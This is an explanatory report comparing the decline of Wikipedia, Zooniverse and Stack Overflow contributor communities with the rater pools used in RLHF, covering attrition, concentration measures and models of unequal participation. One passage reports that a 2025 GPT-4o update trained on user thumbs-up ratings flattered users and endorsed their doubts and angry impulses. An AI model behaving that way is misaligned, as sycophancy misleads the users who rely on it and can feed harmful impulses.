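# Does the decline of volunteer communities such as Wikipedia predict the erosion of human feedback rater pools?

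## What could a volunteer encyclopedia tell us about the people who rate AI answers?

Developers of AI chatbots train them partly on human judgment. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and trains the chatbot to give more answers of the kind people preferred. The people who make the choices are called raters, and those who contribute to the same dataset, or the same continuing stream of data, form a rater pool. Some raters are volunteers and some are users of the product, but most of those who supply data for the leading models are paid.

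Rater pools are young, and the companies that run them publish little about them. Wikipedia and other volunteer projects have a much longer public record. Most of their contributors leave soon after joining, a small core does most of the work, and the active community tends to shrink after some years of growth. If rater pools follow the same pattern, a chatbot with millions of users could end up reflecting the tastes of a few dozen people. If they don't, perhaps because pay changes who stays or companies can always hire more raters, the comparison with Wikipedia will mislead anyone who uses it to plan.

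### Peer production

In peer production, many people, mostly unpaid, make a shared good such as an encyclopedia. Benkler, in *Peer Production and Cooperation*, identifies three features: contributors decide what needs doing and then do it, their motives vary and many have nothing to do with money, and owning the project does not by itself give anyone the right to manage the work. When the volunteer editors of the travel guide Wikitravel disliked the policies of the company that owned the site, they used its freely licensed articles to start Wikivoyage.

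Benkler separates all this from crowdsourcing, where a task designer specifies a small job in advance and hands it out to many people. The standard example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, but crowdsourcing can also be unpaid. Benkler includes the reCAPTCHA system, which had people decipher words from scanned books to get into a website, because the users had no say in what the task was.

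By this test, most rating of AI answers is crowdsourcing, even when it is unpaid. A Wikipedia editor notices that an article is missing and decides to write it, while a rater receives a question and two answers and picks one. Whatever happened to Wikipedia because its editors were free to choose their work and govern themselves may therefore not carry over to raters, but the effects of wide differences in people's spare time and enthusiasm are more likely to.

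### From a choice between two answers to a reward model

Preference data records which answer a rater judged better. Developers usually train on it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters compare or rank a model's answers. Second, where several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores any possible answer. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

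The standard reward model assumes that the chance a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the model can make them, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices.

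The formula includes the question and each answer but not the rater, so the model learns one set of scores for everybody. Unless the developer reweights the data, a rater who supplies 60% of the comparisons accounts for 60% of the terms in that average.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented case. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a modest amount of work produced many comparisons. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

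Since then, language models have taken over much of the judging. Lambert puts the cost of one human judgment at a dollar or more, and that of one AI judgment at less than a cent. Lambert also reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although how they balance human and AI data is not public.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tests whether it matters who the raters are, using MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers. Jha used only the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Even among these, experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time (counting a tie as a verdict) and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' judgments produced the same overall ranking of the six AI models in the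 dataset. Jha warns against taking much comfort from that, because by the same arithmetic a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing somewhere. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it may well pick up the differences that a ranking averages away, but Jha did not train one to test this.

Excluding some raters can affect the results as much as choosing between groups of raters. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

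However, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of new raters almost as well as those of the raters they were trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and the choices of the others 69.6% of the time. But all the raters belonged to one small team working for the same employer, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that team.

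Whether a narrow pool is a fault depends on what the developer wants from it. If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, Coyne argues, the developer should pick people who will judge as the designers would. A few well-briefed raters could do this. If raters supply evidence about facts, their expertise matters more than how many there are. But a developer may instead want to know what a community thinks, or to give the public some real authority over how the system behaves. Both purposes need something like a representative sample, which a pool that has shrunk to a few enthusiasts no longer provides.

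### Three kinds of rater pool

Volunteers in open projects are the most similar to Wikipedia's editors. They know they are adding to a shared resource, and they can stop whenever they like. Common Voice, an open collection of recorded speech, works this way, though its contributors provide recordings rather than ratings of AI answers.

Ordinary users rate AI answers while doing something else. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 32 AI products and features that asked their users for feedback, from ChatGPT to shopping assistants. Sometimes the user chooses between two answers, as on Arena, a public site for comparing models. More often the user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Such a click isn't strictly preference data, because it doesn't compare answers, but a developer can still turn it into a reward.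 Nobody recruits these raters, so the pool consists of whoever chooses to give feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on user feedback can go wrong. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. According to the company, several changes combined to cause the problem. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the new signal probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

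The third kind of pool consists of paid workers. Many do crowdwork, small online tasks that usually pay by the piece, while others work by the hour for a company that sells data to AI developers. The developer or its supplier decides who gets in, what they rate and when the work stops. These pools vary widely in size. InstructGPT had 40 contractors, while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in five countries, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour and told to go only by their own opinions.

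### Attrition and concentration

Attrition is the loss of contributors over time. To measure it, researchers take everyone who joined in the same period (a cohort) and calculate the share still active after a set interval. If 1,000 people start rating in January and 80 of them rate anything in June, the cohort's five-month retention is 8%. A head count can miss attrition because a pool with 100 active raters every month may contain the same 100 people all year or a new 100 each time. Retention figures also don't show why people left, since a rater who got bored and a rater whose contract ended both count as lost.

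Concentration is the degree to which a few contributors supply most of the work. The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all contributions that comes from the most active people, such as the top 1%.

The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. Line up all contributors from least to most active, and let L(p) be the share of the work done by the bottom fraction p of them. Then

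G = 1 − 2 × (the area under L(p) from p = 0 to p = 1).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person in a large pool does everything. For the Pashto part of Common Voice, *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.941 across 6,654 speakers.

The third measure is the effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It gives the number of equally active raters that would produce the same concentration. Suppose five raters supply 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10% of the comparisons. The sum of the squares is 0.36 plus four times 0.01, or 0.40, so the effective number of raters is 1 divided by 0.40, or 2.5. Their Gini coefficient of 0.4 is less mild than it sounds, because the maximum for five people is 0.8.

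These measures can give very different results. If ten raters share the work equally, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the effective number is 10. If 90 casual raters then join and contribute 1% of the ratings between them, the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.89, although the data have hardly changed and the effective number rises only to 10.2. A high Gini coefficient may mean only that a project let many people try it once. The effective number is usually a better guide to what a reward model learns, but it reflects only how much each rater contributes, so ten equally active raters with identical tastes still count as ten.

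Attrition and concentration can each occur without the other. The five raters above could all stay for years while their effective number remained at 2.5. A pool could also replace all its members every month while the work was divided equally among them, which would be total attrition with no concentration.

Turnover can broaden a dataset. In a hypothetical pool with ten places, each supplying 100 ratings a month, the effective number of raters over a year is 10 if the same ten people stay throughout. If one person stays and the other nine places change hands every month, 109 people contribute and the effective number rises to 57. That much turnover would alarm anyone running a volunteer community, because the community loses experience with every departure. A developer who wants many opinions might welcome it if new people keep coming and learn the task quickly.

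### Four predictions

The volunteer precedent bundles together several claims that could turn out true or false separately.

1. Most raters leave soon after joining. Cohort retention tests this directly. It fails if most of a cohort is still rating months later, and the fair comparison is with periods when there was work to do.

2. A small core does most of the rating. Here the top share and the effective number are the figures to look at, over the whole dataset and not just one busy week.

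3. The pool shrinks because newcomers stop replacing those who leave. This is a claim about a cause as well as a number. Joseph (2025), in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, reports research by Benjamin Mako Hill of the University of Washington, who found that successful volunteer sites grow steeply and then, after five to seven years, see a gradual decline in new content. Attempts to contribute keep rising all the while. Hill's explanation is that the sites raise barriers against vandals and manipulators, and the barriers keep out good newcomers as well. A rater pool that contracts because a company has stopped buying ratings has also shrunk, but it has not followed Wikipedia's path.

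4. The core's tastes come to stand for everyone's. This needs the second prediction to hold, and it needs the core to differ from other people in ways that affect their choices. It is also the hardest to test, because a skewed reward model does not prove a skewed pool. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of different social groups and found some groups consistently ahead. But how closely a reward model matched people's opinions overall depended more on which model the researchers picked than on which group they compared it with. To pin a skew on the core, a researcher would have to train on the same comparisons with and without the most active raters and see what changed.

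## What happened to contributors on Wikipedia and other volunteer projects?

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that English Wikipedia grew from hundreds of active editors in 2001 to thousands by 2004 and 56,400 in March 2007, after which the number began to fall. An active editor is a registered person who makes at least five edits in a month. *Why are editors leaving the world's biggest encyclopedia?* (Robertson, 2013) gives a lower peak of 51,000 editors, which fell to 31,000 by the summer of 2013, a loss of 39% in six years.

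A community can shrink because veterans leave faster than before, or because too few newcomers stay to replace the veterans who leave at the usual rate. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, commissioned the *Editor Trends Study* to find out which had happened. The study concluded that the people leaving were newcomers, and well-meaning ones rather than vandals. It counted someone as a new Wikipedian only after ten edits, so that group excludes anyone who gave up sooner.

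Bayer and WereSpielChequers (2011) covered the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper in *Foundation reports editor trends, technology plans and communication changes*. Retention began to drop in 2005, while the number of active editors was growing rapidly. For about two years, Wikipedia kept a shrinking share of each cohort, but so many people were joining that the number of active editors still rose.

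### How newcomers fared

Halfaker and colleagues wanted to explain why fewer newcomers were staying on Wikipedia. They first had to consider whether the newcomers themselves had got worse. The keenest people might have joined early and the later arrivals might have been more careless, in which case rejecting more of the newcomers' edits would mean that Wikipedia was working as it should.

To check, the team drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five coders, two of them researchers and three of them Wikipedia volunteers, reviewed each newcomer's first editing session, which ended once an hour passed without an edit. The software hid the dates so that the era could not influence the coders' ratings. The coders sorted newcomers into four groups: vandals, people who damaged articles for fun, people who meant well but added nothing useful, and people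 who made valuable contributions. They agreed less than the team had hoped, so the analysis used only two groups, counting newcomers as "desirable" if they at least meant well. With two groups, 93.6% of the individual verdicts matched the group's verdict.

The share of desirable newcomers in the sample fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then held roughly steady. The number of active editors didn't begin to decline until 2007.

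The community's treatment of desirable newcomers did change around the peak. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of them had at least one first-session edit reverted (undone by restoring the earlier version of the article). A year later it was 18.2%. Over the same twelve months, the share who survived, meaning they made another edit between two and six months after their first session, fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The samples were small, with around 80 desirable newcomers in each half-year, so those survival rates amount to roughly 20 people in early 2006 and 9 in early 2007. The drop is believable mainly because survival stayed low in later half-years.

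The team then used a logistic regression to test whether rejection predicted leaving. Among 1,708 desirable newcomers, the odds of staying were about 40% lower for those whose edits were reverted in their first session and about 55% lower for those whose work was deleted. The odds were roughly twice as high for newcomers who received a message from another editor, but that result is hard to interpret because people who stay longer give others more time to write to them.

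Automated tools made rejection faster and less personal. From 2006, volunteers ran bots that reverted obvious vandalism. By 2012 the busiest bot, ClueBot NG, was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools left the decision to a volunteer but sped up the work. Huggle, for example, lines up suspicious edits and lets a volunteer approve or reject each with one click. The share of reverts of desirable newcomers in the sample that were made with these tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40% in 2010.

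Under Wikipedia's etiquette, an editor who disagrees with a revert should raise it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert should answer. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often experienced editors answered newcomers within a week. Editors who reverted by hand replied 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% of the time. The major bots were not programmed to reply and never did. Still, 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a tool reverted their edits.

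In the regression, a revert made with a tool reduced newcomers' odds of staying more than an ordinary revert did. For desirable newcomers, the estimate is so imprecise that the additional effect could range from almost nothing to making departure nearly certain. The estimate is much more precise among 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, whose odds of staying fell by a further half, but that group includes vandals.

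Newcomers who did stay found the rules harder to change. The community adopted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011, people proposed only 16. Edits to existing policy pages also became more likely to be reverted, and the risk was greater for newer editors.

### How much of the loss does rejection explain?

First-session reverts explain less of the fall in newcomer survival than the paper's reputation suggests. If the only difference between the newcomers of early 2006 and early 2007 had been that the share reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, about 21% of the 2007 group would have survived, even if every reverted newcomer had left for good. The actual figure was 11.7%, so most of the fall must have come from something else.

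Other forms of rejection may still explain some of the decline. The revert figures leave out deleted pages, anything after the first session and the effect of being greeted by a warning. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users got their first message from an automated tool. But in the regression, newcomer survival also fell from year to year after allowing for reverts, deletions and tools. Halfaker and colleagues say only that the community's reaction caused the decline "at least in part".

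Reverts aren't random either. Even among well-meaning newcomers, clumsy editors are more likely both to be reverted and to lose interest. Because the team put clumsy and valuable newcomers in one group, the regression couldn't fully separate the effect of being reverted from the effect of being clumsy.

Some evidence suggests that reverts do not always drive editors away. *Participation of New Editors after Times of Shock on Wikipedia* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Google search data to find 6,662 surges of public interest in people with Wikipedia articles. The surges brought in many new editors, who for a while participated more than those who arrived in quieter times. Reverts of newcomers also rose, but together with busier discussion pages they were associated with more participation afterwards. Many of these editors were new to the article but not to Wikipedia, so they may have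 been more likely than beginners to take a revert as a correction rather than a snub.

An older explanation for the decline is that the encyclopedia was running out of things to write. Halfaker and colleagues reply that only 0.36% of articles had reached Wikipedia's "good" standard. This doesn't fully rule out the older explanation, because an article can be far from good and still be hard for a beginner to improve. Newcomers in 2009 worked on articles four times as long as newcomers did in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. Progress on the encyclopedia may therefore have been one cause of rejection.

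The paper doesn't track veteran editors. Its argument is that everyone eventually stops editing, so a community lasts only if some newcomers become core members. It relies on the Foundation's study for the claim that veterans weren't driving the decline. The case that the loss of newcomers drove the decline is good, but it rests on two studies that answer different halves of the question.

### Is Wikipedia typical?

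Wikipedia is so unusual that its history may well not apply to other projects. Its decline also began around the time Facebook became hugely popular, so people may have found something else to do online.

Hill and Shaw, in *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?*, compared eight of the largest language editions and found a similar rise and fall across them. The Spanish and Hindi editions peaked even though they had a small fraction of the English edition's articles and had recruited only a fraction of their languages' speakers. This counts against the idea that communities shrink because they run out of articles to write or people to recruit.

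*Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) provided a stronger test. It repeated as much of the Halfaker analysis as possible on wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), which cover subjects such as video games, television series and invented histories. The sample was the top 1% of wikis by number of registered contributors, which Hill and Shaw put at 740 wikis. Because the wikis had started in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of a wiki's age from that of the calendar date. If Facebook had been drawing people away, wikis of all ages should have declined at the same time.

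They didn't. The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined, whenever it had begun.

| Finding on English Wikipedia | Result on the Wikia wikis |
|---|---|
| Active editors increase, then decline | Same pattern, with slower growth |
| A falling share of newcomers survives | Same |
| Rejection of newcomers increases | Yes, but from a much lower level and with a long flat stretch |
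| Reverted newcomers are less likely to stay | Same, with an effect of almost the same size |
| Rules become harder to change, and newer editors have less say | Same, using a looser definition of a rule page |
| Reverts by automated tools do extra damage | Unclear, as bots reverted too few newcomers |
| Well-meaning newcomers keep arriving | No test, because nobody coded the newcomers by hand |
| Deleting newcomers' work drives them away | No test, for lack of data on deleted pages |
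| Users of fast tools ignore newcomers' replies | No test, as such tools were very rare |

The replication establishes the shape of the decline more convincingly than its cause. On the Wikia wikis, rejection rose in the first year, stayed level for most of a wiki's life and rose again in the fourth year, about when the number of active editors tended to start falling. Rejection may have caused the decline, but a tired community may also have become less patient. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against causal conclusions. Their research group, the Community Data Science Collective (2018), went further in the blog post *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* and wrote that no existing research, including their own, explained the pattern in a way they found satisfying.

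The sample also leaves out nearly all failed projects. Hill and Shaw point out that many wikis never attract a second contributor. The rise and decline therefore describes projects that succeeded in attracting contributors.

The barriers that Hill blames for keeping out good newcomers were a response to a rise in damaging edits. Hill and Shaw estimate that about 5% of edits to English Wikipedia were damaging between 2001 and 2004, and around 30%, or 20,000 to 40,000 a day, by 2007. Rater pools face a similar tradeoff, because the checks that remove careless or dishonest raters can also put off honest beginners.

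### Edits, words and words read

Most people who try Wikipedia do very little, and a small group makes a large share of the edits. Bayer and WereSpielChequers reported that, as of March 2011, the 4,000 most prolific editors had made 27% of all edits to English Wikipedia. This core was also becoming more active. An editor needed 11,426 edits to rank in the top 4,000, whereas 5,000 had been enough three years earlier. The number of people with more than 200,000 edits had doubled from ten to twenty in a little over a year.

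People had long argued about whether this means that the core writes Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, one of the founders, said that a few hundred regulars did most of the work, citing a count in which 0.7% of users had made more than half of the edits. Aaron Swartz, in *Who Writes Wikipedia?* (2006), objected that an edit can be anything from a new paragraph to a moved comma. He traced the surviving text of some articles to the people who had typed it, and found that most of it came from occasional contributors, many without accounts, while the regulars mainly tidied and formatted.

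*Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd* (Kittur, Chi and colleagues, 2007) examined how the share of Wikipedia edits made by different groups changed over time. Administrators, the trusted volunteers who can delete pages and block users, made around half of all edits in the early years but only about a tenth by 2006. Ordinary users had taken on a larger share of the work, and counting the words people changed instead of their edits gave a similar result.

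The same year, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*. They credited editors for each word they had added every time someone viewed a page that still contained it, so a sentence that lasted for years in a popular article counted for far more than one that was soon deleted from an obscure page. By this measure, the most active 10% of editors had produced 86% of what people read. The top 0.1% had produced 44%, and their share was growing.

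Both findings can be true. Administrators were a small group, and their share was bound to fall as millions of others arrived, while the top 0.1% includes more people as the project grows. Regulars may also write text that lasts longer or work on more popular articles, either of which would raise their share of words read without raising their share of edits.

Edit counts have since become an even less reliable guide to who does the work. Approved bots now make nearly 40% of all edits, according to *Wikipedia at 25* by Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center.

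Contributions are easier to measure in preference data than on Wikipedia, where an edit may only move a comma. Every comparison normally carries the same weight, so a rater who supplies a fifth of the comparisons accounts for a fifth of the total weight. The size of the core group is a bigger difference. Wikipedia's top 4,000 contributors were a hundred times as many people as the whole InstructGPT contractor team, so the encyclopedia drew on many people's judgments even though its editing was heavily concentrated.

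### Volunteers who only classify

Rating answers is more like citizen science than like editing an encyclopedia. On Zooniverse, a site where the public helps with research, volunteers look at pictures of galaxies or scans of old ships' logs and record what they see. Scientists design the task, and volunteers do as much of it as they like. By Benkler's test this is unpaid crowdsourcing. Volunteers have no articles of their own to defend and no say over the rules.

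*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) covers the first 180 days of seven Zooniverse projects, which together drew about 100,000 volunteers. Most volunteers took part only once and did little. The most active 10% did nearly 80% of the work on average. Some projects attracted far more effort than others, but participation was highly unequal in all seven. Activity tended to decline from the start, though it jumped suddenly when organisers publicised a project or the press covered it.

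Zooniverse is relevant to rater pools because it lacks most of Wikipedia's peculiarities. Nobody reverts volunteers' work with a curt template message, and volunteers don't have many policies to learn. People still leave after one visit, and a small group still does most of the work. Attrition therefore happens even without hostile gatekeepers, though they may make it worse.

The top contributors also worked faster than everyone else, and their speed advantage developed over several sessions, which suggests they had learned the task. Losing them therefore hurts a project more than losing the same number of average volunteers.

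### The record up to 2026

Seets and colleagues used Wikipedia's own statistics to count more than 600,000 accounts across all languages that had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. About 45% of these, or 270,000, were on English Wikipedia. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 56,400 from 2007, which counted only editors who made at least five edits in a month. Wikipedia estimates that over 15 million registered users have ever edited the English edition, so fewer than 2% were active in those 30 days.

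Fewer people are signing up to Wikipedia. In a personal essay also called *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reported that monthly registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. The number of edits rose by 37% over the same period. The one interruption to the decline in registrations came in April 2020, when much of the world was at home and they jumped by 28%, but by 2022 they were falling again.

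Henner finds that the ratio of edits to new registrations has doubled and takes this as a sign of dangerous concentration. But the ratio doesn't measure how edits are distributed among editors, and it would also double if the extra edits came evenly from every existing editor. Henner may still be right that experienced editors are getting harder to replace, but showing that the work has become more concentrated would require tracking the top editors' share of edits over time.

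Registrations also include many people who never edit, so the number of new active editors is a better gauge. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), a public log kept by the Foundation's analysts, shows that this number fell by 20% across all Wikimedia projects between 2019 and 2024. It began to rise in the middle of 2025, but the growth came from Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media. July 2025 brought 2,113 more new active editors than July 2024. Wikidata gained 1,204 and Commons gained 921, slightly more than the whole increase, so the remaining projects, including every edition of Wikipedia, were flat overall. In August, Wikidata and Commons gained 1,272 while the total rose by only 849, so the other projects together lost over 400.

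### Declining or settling?

A shrinking community may be on its way to nothing, or only to a smaller size. A little arithmetic helps to tell these apart. Suppose a project gains n new active editors each month and loses a fixed fraction d of those it has. The number of active editors, N, stops changing when gains equal losses:

n = d × N, so N = n / d.

A community that gains 1,000 members a month and loses 2% of them each month settles at 50,000. If newcomers then become half as likely to stay, so that it gains only 500 a month, it shrinks for years and levels off at about 25,000. After that single drop in retention, the community shrinks further only if recruitment keeps falling or veterans start leaving faster.

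In 2013, English Wikipedia had 61% of its peak number of editors and could have been approaching such a plateau, though it is easy to announce a plateau too early. ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'* reports that, about two and a half years after the peak, Wikimedia described the fall as slight and brief. The number of editors had dropped to 40,000 and stayed there for a year and a half, with new people replacing those who left each month. By 2013, it was 31,000, according to the count that Robertson cites.

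Since then, the number of edits has risen, and by Henner's account so have the number and quality of articles, so the encyclopedia itself is not in decline. But the number of newcomers has kept falling, and in the simple model a community with fewer and fewer newcomers can keep its size only if its members stay longer. English Wikipedia looks much more like a project with a smaller, durable community than a dying one, though the community may not stay at its present size.

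Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer one another's questions, began to decline in about 2014, well before chatbots were an alternative. Gergely Orosz, in *Stack Overflow is almost dead* (2025), links the start of the decline to moderators closing questions more quickly, which would fit the Wikipedia pattern. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could get answers in seconds without being told that their question was a duplicate. Orosz found that by May 2025 the monthly number of new questions had fallen to roughly its level in 2009, soon after the site opened.

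In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as inexperienced ones, whereas Wikipedia had mainly lost newcomers and kept its regulars.

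## Why does a small core end up doing most of the work?

Wikipedia and Zooniverse both rely heavily on a small core, though they work very differently. Researchers have several explanations for this concentration. Contributing may make people more likely to continue (momentum), some people may be more motivated from the start (fixed difference), or an established core may keep everyone else out (gatekeeping). All three can produce the same lopsided totals, but they require different remedies.

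### Momentum

*Strong regularities in online peer production* (Wilkinson, 2008) analysed hundreds of millions of contributions to four online systems and found that a person's chance of stopping is inversely proportional to the number of contributions they have already made. Someone who has made 100 contributions is about a tenth as likely to stop there as someone who has made ten.

In *Feedback loops of attention in peer production*, Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman (2009) looked for a cause using 2.7 million news stories that 373,000 people had submitted to Digg, where readers voted for the stories they liked, and 9.9 million videos that 579,000 people had posted on YouTube. They counted anyone who had posted nothing for three months as having stopped.

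"Feedback Loops of Attention in Peer Production" argues that people keep contributing when their posts get attention. Among 30,157 Digg users who had submitted at least five stories before stopping, more than 4% of fifth-to-last stories became popular, compared with only 2% of last stories. On YouTube, people's final videos were also less popular on average than other videos from the same weeks. People who had posted more had more followers, and their new posts drew more votes or views. Posting therefore brings followers, whose attention keeps people posting.

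Wu and colleagues built a model from this in which a person posts again if the latest submission gets enough attention and otherwise stops. If attention grows in proportion to the number of submissions, the chance of stopping after the nth one shrinks roughly as 1/n. This produces a power law, in which the number of people who make at least n contributions is proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power. Very few people make many contributions, but far more do than if everyone had the same fixed chance of stopping each time.

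The evidence for the attention loop is only correlational. People who are losing interest may submit weaker stories, in which case fading interest would explain both why their stories got little attention and why they left. The growth in attention may also be partly an illusion, because only those who kept going have a hundredth submission, and they may have been better at picking stories from the start. The researchers calculated the chance of stopping from people's final totals, dividing the number who stopped at n contributions by the number who got at least that far, so they did not observe any individual's chance falling.

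Most raters have no audience, so attention is unlikely to keep them going, but practice might. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Thermodynamic Principles in Social Collaborations*, suggest that each Wikipedia edit takes less effort than the one before. Rating could work the same way once a person has learned the instructions.

### What the rule produces

In the simplest version of the momentum model, the chance of stopping after the i-th contribution is 1/(i + 1). Half of all contributors stop after their first contribution, a third of the rest stop after their second, and a quarter of those still left stop after their third. To make at least n contributions, a person must carry on n − 1 times in a row, and the chance of that is

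1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Suppose 10,000 people follow this rule and nobody can make more than 10,000 contributions. On average, the work then divides as follows.

| Contributions per person | People | Share of all contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 2 to 9 | 4,000 | 15% |
| 10 to 99 | 900 | 23% |
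| 100 to 999 | 90 | 23% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 | 34% |

Of the 10,000 people who take part, the 1% who reach 100 contributions do about 57% of the work, and the top 10% do 80%. If all 10,000 were raters, the effective number of raters would be about 48.

Everyone in this example starts out equally enthusiastic, and the pool doesn't have to shrink. If 1,000 people joined such a project every month and everyone still active contributed once a month, it would have about 3,100 active contributors after a year and 3,800 after two. Work can be highly concentrated in a growing community, so concentration alone is not a sign of decline.

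Some real sites come close to these figures. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A Portals* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2019) examined Stack Overflow's records up to August 2016. Of the people who had answered at least one question, 47.7% had answered only one. The 1% of users with the most posts had written 50.5% of all answers. On Digg, about 0.9% of submitters posted more than 100 stories.

The close match is partly luck, because the model's results depend heavily on the contribution ceiling and how quickly people drop out. If the ceiling is 1,000 contributions instead of 10,000, the top 1% do 44% of the work and the effective number of raters rises to about 280. If the chance of stopping after i contributions is 2/(i + 2), so that two-thirds of people leave after one contribution and half of the rest after two, the top 1% do only about 14% of the work.

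The effort of contributing may determine which of these patterns a project shows. Wilkinson found that the number of contributors drops more steeply as contributions per person rise when contributing is harder, and Peng and colleagues cite Digg as an easy case and Wikipedia as a hard one. If that holds for raters, a few people should account for a larger share of quick thumbs-up clicks than of comparisons that take several minutes of careful reading.

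Contributions to difficult work can still be very unequal. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) examines five Polymath projects, in which mathematicians tackled research problems together in blog comments. Each project had between 57 and 199 contributors, and in four of the five the most active 10% wrote about 80% of the posts. Occasional participants mattered more than their share of posts suggests, because a single post sometimes sent the work in a new direction, which a single comparison in a large preference dataset can't do.

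The power law may be only an approximation. *Homogeneous temporal activity patterns in a large online communication space* (2007) found that 53% of commenters on the technology forum Slashdot wrote three comments or fewer, whereas the simple model predicts 75%. The Slashdot data look like a power law on a graph but failed a statistical test for one, and the paper proposed a different skewed curve. P2P Models' *Power law distribution* describes similar doubts about the power law in wikis. The 1/n rule is best read as showing that small, repeated decisions to carry on can produce extreme inequality, not as a forecast for any particular pool.

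### People who arrive keener

The rival explanation is that the core was different from the start. *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen, 2009) traced Wikipedia's most prolific editors back to their first edits and found that they did significantly more than other newcomers on their first day. They tended to start intensely, ease off a little and then stay fairly active. If momentum alone explained the core, its future members would start out like everyone else and only gradually become more active than them.

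Momentum may still play a part. The study mostly measured how much people edited, not whether they kept editing, which is what momentum concerns, and early success could encourage someone even during a busy first day. The researchers also identified prolific editors by their eventual totals, so anyone who began with a burst of edits was more likely to count as prolific. But a gap that opens within hours is hard to explain unless people arrive with different amounts of enthusiasm or spare time.

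Totals alone cannot show whether people become more committed as they contribute. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of stopping after each contribution, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance is one half, so half of the people stop after their first contribution. Those who remain tend to have lower chances, averaging one third. After the next round of departures, the average is one quarter. The group follows the 1/(i + 1) rule exactly and produces the same table as before, although no individual has become more committed.

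Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, showed this sorting effect with customers of a subscription business. In one of two groups, 37% of customers left in the first year, but only 5.5% of those remaining left in the twelfth. The rate can fall this way without customers growing more loyal. A model in which each customer's chance of leaving never changed, fitted to the first seven years of data, predicted how many would remain after twelve years to within 4% for both groups.

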